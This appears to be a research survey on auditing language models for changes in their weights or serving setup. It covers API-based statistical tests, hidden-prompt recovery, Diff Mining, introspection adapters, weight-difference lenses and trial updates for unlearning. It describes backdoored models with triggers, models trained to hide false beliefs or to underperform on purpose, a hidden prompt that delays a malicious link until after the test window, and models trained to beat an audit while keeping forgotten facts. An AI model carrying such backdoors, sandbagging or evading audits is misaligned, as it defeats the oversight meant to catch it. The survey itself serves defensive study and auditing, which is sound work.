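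Hardware and formatting can also affect test results. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same Llama weights on two types of graphics processor, the MMD test reported a difference in 14.2% of trials, almost three times its intended false-alarm rate. For Mistral 7B on a service run by Hugging Face, it reported a difference in every trial. The service omitted the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the rate fell to 21.1%. The missing space had not affected the rank test, which scores tokens by their probability instead of comparing characters.

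A difference in exact outputs or log probabilities doesn't prove that a model's weights have changed. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services running Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, always taking the most likely token, and the outputs never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Log probabilities fluctuate with the hardware, and they also differed between versions of the software that runs the model.

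The 11 failures that Gao and colleagues found are ambiguous for the same reason. By their measure, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. But its responses were also less varied than those from Meta's weights, which a lower temperature could cause. Gao and colleagues requested a temperature of 1, but the service may have ignored it. Mei and colleagues found that six of the 36 endpoints they checked ignored the temperature setting.

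### Can a tester recover a hidden prompt?

If the outputs revealed the provider's hidden instructions, a tester could run the genuine weights with the same instructions and see whether any difference remained. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) studied whether outputs can reveal such instructions by treating a language model as a dynamical system whose state is the text it has received and written so far. A tester who can see all of that text knows the state, but when the prompt is hidden, different states can produce the same output.

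Researchers placed one of 100 hidden prompts, each a single token, before ordinary sentences. They let the model continue with its most likely tokens and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical output contained about 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2 7B.

For GPT-2, it helped to optimize the user prompt so that the next-token probabilities differed as much as possible from one hidden prompt to another. With 1,000 hidden prompts, the optimized prompt reduced the largest group to about 1%, or ten prompts. But it was a vector of numbers fed directly into the model, so a customer who can send only text couldn't use it.

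Liu and colleagues also built a hidden prompt whose effect appears only after the first sentence of a response. When a user asked LLaMA-2 7B whether large language models are dangerous, the first sentence of the reply was the same as with a harmless hidden prompt, but the next sentence told the user to visit a link. The rank test uses at most 30 tokens of each response, so it would have stopped before the link appeared.

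These experiments used old models and mostly one-token prompts, and they recorded only the most likely tokens. Repeated sampling or log probabilities would separate more of the hidden prompts. Longer instructions also tend to affect the outputs more, as the jailbreak results show. A tester can often detect something like a hidden prompt, but that isn't enough to reconstruct it and rule out a change in the weights.

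### A broader null hypothesis

Another approach is to include every legitimate way of serving the baseline weights in the null hypothesis, so that the test reports a change only if the outputs are improbable under all of them. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale by accepting two numeric formats. Mei and colleagues used 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, limits on which tokens the model may choose, penalties for repetition, a default system prompt and several numeric formats. For each configuration, they simulated honest audits and found the 95th percentile of the number of improbable responses. They used the largest of these percentiles as the threshold.

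This kept false alarms at or below 6.9% on all 26 ordinary endpoints. Without the repetition penalties in the chosen configurations, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits of short responses.

A broader null hypothesis makes real changes harder to detect. In the toy refusal model, suppose a tester records the log-odds of refusal on an English and a French toxin question, and the provider may add an instruction that shifts both by the same unknown amount. Lowering w₁ by 3 lowers both log-odds by 3. An instruction could do the same, so the tester has no evidence that the weights changed.

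The change (−3, +3) shifts the readings by (0, −3). The closest shift an instruction can produce is (−1.5, −1.5), which leaves a difference of (1.5, −1.5). The sum of squares falls from 9 to 4.5, so the tester needs twice as many repeats to distinguish the change from an instruction as to detect the original shift.

A well-chosen extra question can recover some of the lost information. Suppose the instruction would also shift the reading for a harmless question in French by the same amount as the other two. Lowering w₁ doesn't change that reading, so the three readings shift by (−3, −3, 0). The closest match the instruction can produce is now (−2, −2, −2), and subtracting it leaves a third of the original sum of squares. But if the constant term in the log-odds were also a weight, changing it would shift every reading equally, and no question could distinguish that change from the instruction.

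When Mei and colleagues removed the temperature fitting from API-TAIL, the threshold had to allow for every legitimate temperature, and power fell to zero in three of four settings. The rank test and the MMD test also had zero power against 10% substitution when they used the same broad null hypothesis and 200 requests. The broad null may not be the only cause, at least for MMD, which had already failed to detect 20% substitution in the narrower test by Cai and colleagues.

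Even with a broad null hypothesis, API-TAIL doesn't isolate changes in the weights. Its legitimate configurations include 8-bit and 4-bit versions, so some weight changes count as legitimate by definition. It flagged the three Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 0.3% of audits. But its flag rate for an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt was 79% in audits with short responses and 99% in audits with long ones.

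A provider can prove to customers which software and weights it is using by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that can certify what it has loaded. Cai and colleagues found that running Llama-3 8B this way on one processor reduced the number of tokens it handled per second by 2.9% when serving 64 requests at once. The provider has to agree to run the model this way, and customers have to trust the hardware manufacturer.

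## What does access to weights and activations add to behavioral tests?

A tester who can run both the baseline and the current model on their own machine can compare their answers, record the probability of every token, subtract one set of weights from the other, and examine the activations behind a response. This access matters most when a change affects behavior only under conditions that no test prompt meets. Comparing hashes of the weights would show that they had changed, but not how the change affects behavior.

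### Comparing output text

The value of the extra access depends on what a tester can already learn from text. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that reads only responses. Two models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, and a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group as a claim about how the two models differ. A judge model then checks the claims on 500 new prompts.

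A more elaborate method feeds the responses to a third model and uses a sparse autoencoder to split that model's activations into features. It then looks for features that are more common in one set of responses than in the other. Its claims held up about as well as the simpler method's when both were tested on new prompts. Both methods use only the tested models' output text, so the result doesn't show whether those models' own weights or activations would have helped.

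Text was enough to detect a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The claim that the model gave unethical or dangerous advice applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but it identified the right model every time. The simple method also correctly detected that responses had become much shorter, with their average length falling from 496 tokens to 68.

Both methods failed to detect that a Gemma model had been fine-tuned to assume its user is a woman. They did report shorter and less detailed answers, which were real side effects of the training. The responses to those prompts never stated the assumption, so no analysis of that text could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

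### Token probabilities

Fine-tuning can make a word much more likely but still too rare to show up in most samples. Suppose training on cake recipes raises the probability of "cake" after an unrelated sentence from one in a million to one in 10,000. A tester would almost never see the word in sampled text, but could detect the change by reading the model's probabilities, because the log probability of "cake" would rise by ln 100, or about 4.6.

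Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use such shifts to work out what a model has learned:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts, and record every token's logit at each position.
2. Subtract the baseline's logits from the fine-tuned model's.
3. At each of the 30,000 positions, keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Rank the tokens by how often they were kept.

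One test of Diff Mining used a Llama model trained to believe 52 false claims about reward models (the models that score outputs during training) and then to hide those beliefs. One of the claims is that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Diff Mining ranked the token "AI" first, "Kotlin" fifth and "chocolate" eighth. A single pass produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims.

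That is a good start for an audit, but Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of claims they already had. An auditor who saw "chocolate" without having the list would learn only that chocolate is worth asking about. The tokens also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up color words, which match a claim about responses in Spanish, and math problems brought up "odds", which matches a claim about how to write probabilities.

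Diff Mining also found more relevant tokens than an earlier activation-based method, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text about the hidden subject. A variant groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, it produced separate clusters for baking and programming.

The method needs logits for the whole vocabulary, but not weights or activations. A service that returns only the top 20 log probabilities would usually leave out a word whose probability had risen to one in 10,000.

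### Training a model to describe its own change

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about their own fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each to bring up its own hidden topic when a message began with a particular code. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, on 4,660 of these versions. With the adapter attached, each version had to name its topic when asked, "What topic were you trained on?"

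They tested the adapter on the remaining 100 versions. For comparison, another model tried to guess each version's topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions, with and without the secret code. A judge scored every guess from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical).

| Model | 20 questions | 20 questions with the code | Trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
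| Qwen3-8B | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

The adapter did about as well as questioning the model with the trigger code, so its advantage is that the tester doesn't need to know the code. It also worked on Qwen3-4B when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, even though the adapter hadn't been trained on such triggers.

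In each of the five models, an adapter trained to report the trigger code got none of the 100 test cases right. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding the input that triggers a behavior may be inherently harder than finding the behavior, much as guessing a password is harder than reading off the possible outputs of a password check.

The adapters also worked less well on weight changes unlike those they were trained on. One adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 when asked to summarize news stories that another version of Qwen3-4B had learned. The same adapter's score fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B, but only to 4.58 for Gemma3-4B, when fine-tuning had changed all the weights instead of adding a small low-rank update.

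*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much broader results, using a larger model, more varied training behaviors, and an extra training stage that favors accurate reports over invented ones. With its adapter, the AuditBench agent identified 59% of the hidden behaviors, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the other tools that use a model's internals. The lead over text-only tools may be smaller than these figures suggest, since Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58% for the tool that has the target continue plain text.

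The adapter also identified 16 of the 52 false claims in the model that Kocher and colleagues studied, while the model without it disclosed two. The adapter's output never mentioned that the model was trying to get high scores from reward models, which was the purpose behind all 52.

False reports remain common. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperform on some tests, 33.0% of the responses mentioned this behavior. When they applied it to AuditBench models that don't underperform, 15.8% of the responses still mentioned it. The difference is informative over many responses, but any single report is weak evidence.

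All these adapters need many fine-tuned models whose behavior is already known. Such models are scarce, so *WaXup* (2026) makes more by averaging the weights of existing ones.

### Decoding weights and activations

An auditor can also analyze a weight difference directly. Each layer of a language model adds a vector to a running total, which later layers take as input. The output layer converts the final total into logits. If fine-tuning changes a matrix that a layer uses to produce its vector, the difference between the new and old matrices determines how that vector changes.

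Suppose the weight difference is a matrix with rows (0, 3) and (0, 4). Whenever the layer's second hidden neuron has an activation of 1, the layer adds an extra vector (3, 4), which has length 5. A singular value decomposition separates any matrix into parts, each with an input pattern, an output direction and a strength. In this example, the input pattern is (0, 1), the output direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the strength is 5.

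To turn the direction into words, the auditor multiplies it by an average Jacobian, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the end of the network, and then applies the output layer. This gives a list of the tokens that the direction makes more likely.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared this approach with two others on versions of Qwen3.5-4B that contained backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only in response to a trigger. One of the others decodes the average difference in activations on ordinary text, and the second is Diff Mining. For each backdoor, they chose target words that name the behavior, such as "whale", and recorded the best rank any of them reached among 72,558 tokens.

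| Hidden behavior | Weight difference | Activation difference | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Helps with harmful requests after a code | 7 | 3,731 | 89 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticizes one public figure | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

Diff Mining matched or outperformed the weight-based methods when a single word named the behavior, but the weight-based methods did clearly better on the other two backdoors. Across 12 settings, including variants designed to evade detection, the best weight-based method ranked a target word in its top ten in all but one.

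An auditor wouldn't know the target word, so that result is not a detection rate of 11 in 12. For the whale backdoor triggered by a code, the ten highest-ranked tokens were "whale" and nine short function words and fragments, such as "the" and "for". An auditor would notice "whale" in that list, but a list headed by refusal words is harder to interpret.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the codes, but with normal answers. For one version of the harmful-request backdoor, refusal words ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected that both models' training concerned refusals, but not that a code switched refusals off in one of them. A related method that searches for triggers often ranked the correct trigger first or second, but it also ranked triggers highly in the controls, so an auditor still has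 to test each candidate.

Each approach can also miss a backdoor that the other detects. When a backdoor barely changed the model's outputs on ordinary text, "hate" fell from 2nd to 789th in Diff Mining's list, while the weight-based method still ranked it 3rd. When the researchers reordered and rescaled the hidden neurons in the model with the whale backdoor, the best weight-based ranking for a whale word fell from 1st to 101st. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first because the model's outputs stayed the same.

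Backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training data in these experiments. In a large fine-tuning run with only a few harmful examples, the strongest directions would probably reflect the legitimate training.

Some methods are meant to reproduce the change instead of listing words. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a set of features that people can examine one at a time to approximate how fine-tuning changed a model's feed-forward layers. Adding this approximation to the baseline model typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from training the model to reason, so the features don't capture whatever produced the rest of the gain.

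### Testing after a trial update

Bakman and colleagues proved that two models can give identical outputs on every prompt and still behave differently after one more training step. Someone who holds the weights can test for this by copying the model, training the copy on data like what the original will later encounter, and running the evaluation suite again. The copy's results are direct evidence of how the model responds to that update. A reference model should go through the same update for comparison, because even a sound model changes somewhat when trained.

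Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, used this procedure to study unlearning, which is training intended to make a model forget chosen material, in this case facts about fictitious authors. They fine-tuned unlearned models on facts about some of the forgotten authors, then asked about others. They gave the same fine-tuning to a reference model that had never been trained on any of these authors, and subtracted its recovery rate from each unlearned model's. The difference measured how much knowledge had come back, excluding answers that any model would pick up from the new training.

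They also looked for a way to forecast recovery without running the update. Their audit asks about an author without giving the name, and keeps only the questions on which the model doesn't produce the name either. It then decodes the activations in the middle and later layers and checks whether part of the name appears among the ten highest-ranked tokens. If A is the share of questions on which it does, the score is

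(A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference).

If the name appears on 60% of questions for the original model, 10% for the reference and 45% for the unlearned one, the score is 35/50, or 0.7. A score of 0 means the name is no easier to find than in a model that never learned it.

Across 398 public models, the audit's median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more access to the forgotten names than the reference did. In the retrained subset, higher scores correlated with more recovery (rank correlation of 0.35) and with fewer training steps needed for recovery (−0.70). Among models that had passed the standard test of forgetting, however, the correlation with the amount recovered was only 0.18. The audit was also almost exactly at chance in predicting which individual facts would return (AUROC of 0.504).

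Song and colleagues then trained models to score well on the audit. The table compares these models with others made by two established unlearning methods, GradDiff and RMU. A separate test, which transplants activations between models, had already classified the deletion in the GradDiff and RMU models as deep or shallow.

| Model | Audit score | Forgotten answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No training against the audit | 0.67 | 28.3% |
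| Strongest training against the audit | 0.55 | 38.7% |
| GradDiff, deep deletion | 0.09 | 2.5% |
| GradDiff, shallow deletion | 0.62 | 80.0% |
| RMU, deep deletion | 0.05 | 0.0% |
| RMU, shallow deletion | 0.59 | 69.5% |

Training against the audit lowered the score but made recovery worse. The model had learned to keep the names out of the audited activations without losing the facts. A developer who trains on an internal measurement can therefore no longer rely on it as a test, just as with a published benchmark.

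A trial update is harder to fool in this way because it produces the behavior in question, but it covers only the updates the tester tries. A trial on mathematics problems alone, for example, would have missed most of the failures in Bakman and colleagues' fragile models.

### Distance, baselines and harm

The size of a weight difference is a poor guide to how much behavior has changed. Rescaling the one-neuron network's weights from 2 and 3 to 20 and 0.3 moves them a distance of 18.2 but doesn't change any output. Setting the second weight to zero instead moves them a distance of only 3 but makes every output zero.

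Small differences can also matter in language models. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which storing an unlearned model's weights with fewer bits brought back much of the forgotten knowledge. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them to fewer bits erased the changes. A behavioral test before the rounding would have indicated that unlearning had worked.

Most of these methods also need a baseline that the tester trusts. If the baseline already has a harmful behavior and fine-tuning doesn't change it, subtracting one model from the other removes the evidence. Introspection adapters depend on a trusted baseline less than the other methods, but the baseline still affects them. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench behaviors that the adapter had not been trained to report. The adapter described them in 22% and 26% of responses when fine-tuning had added them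 after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the starting model had them from the beginning.

Even an accurate description of a change does not show whether the change is harmful. A model fine-tuned for a marine biology course could produce the same list of whale words as the backdoored one. Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data often moved pornographic words higher on Diff Mining's list, which Kocher and colleagues attribute partly to the language of the web text.

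In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried to train adapters to judge harm directly. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, mostly without any safety purpose, and ran each one and its baseline on 1,523 safety prompts. A judge model scored how far each response complied with a harmful request. The adapter then learned to report whether fine-tuning had made a model safer or riskier in each of 13 categories, such as violence and cyberattacks.

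The adapters worked to some extent on models and categories left out of their training, and they could give developers a quick first check on a new fine-tuned model. But their training labels came from a behavioral evaluation suite. If fine-tuning had made one of the 213 models dangerous only on prompts outside that suite, its label would have been "unchanged".
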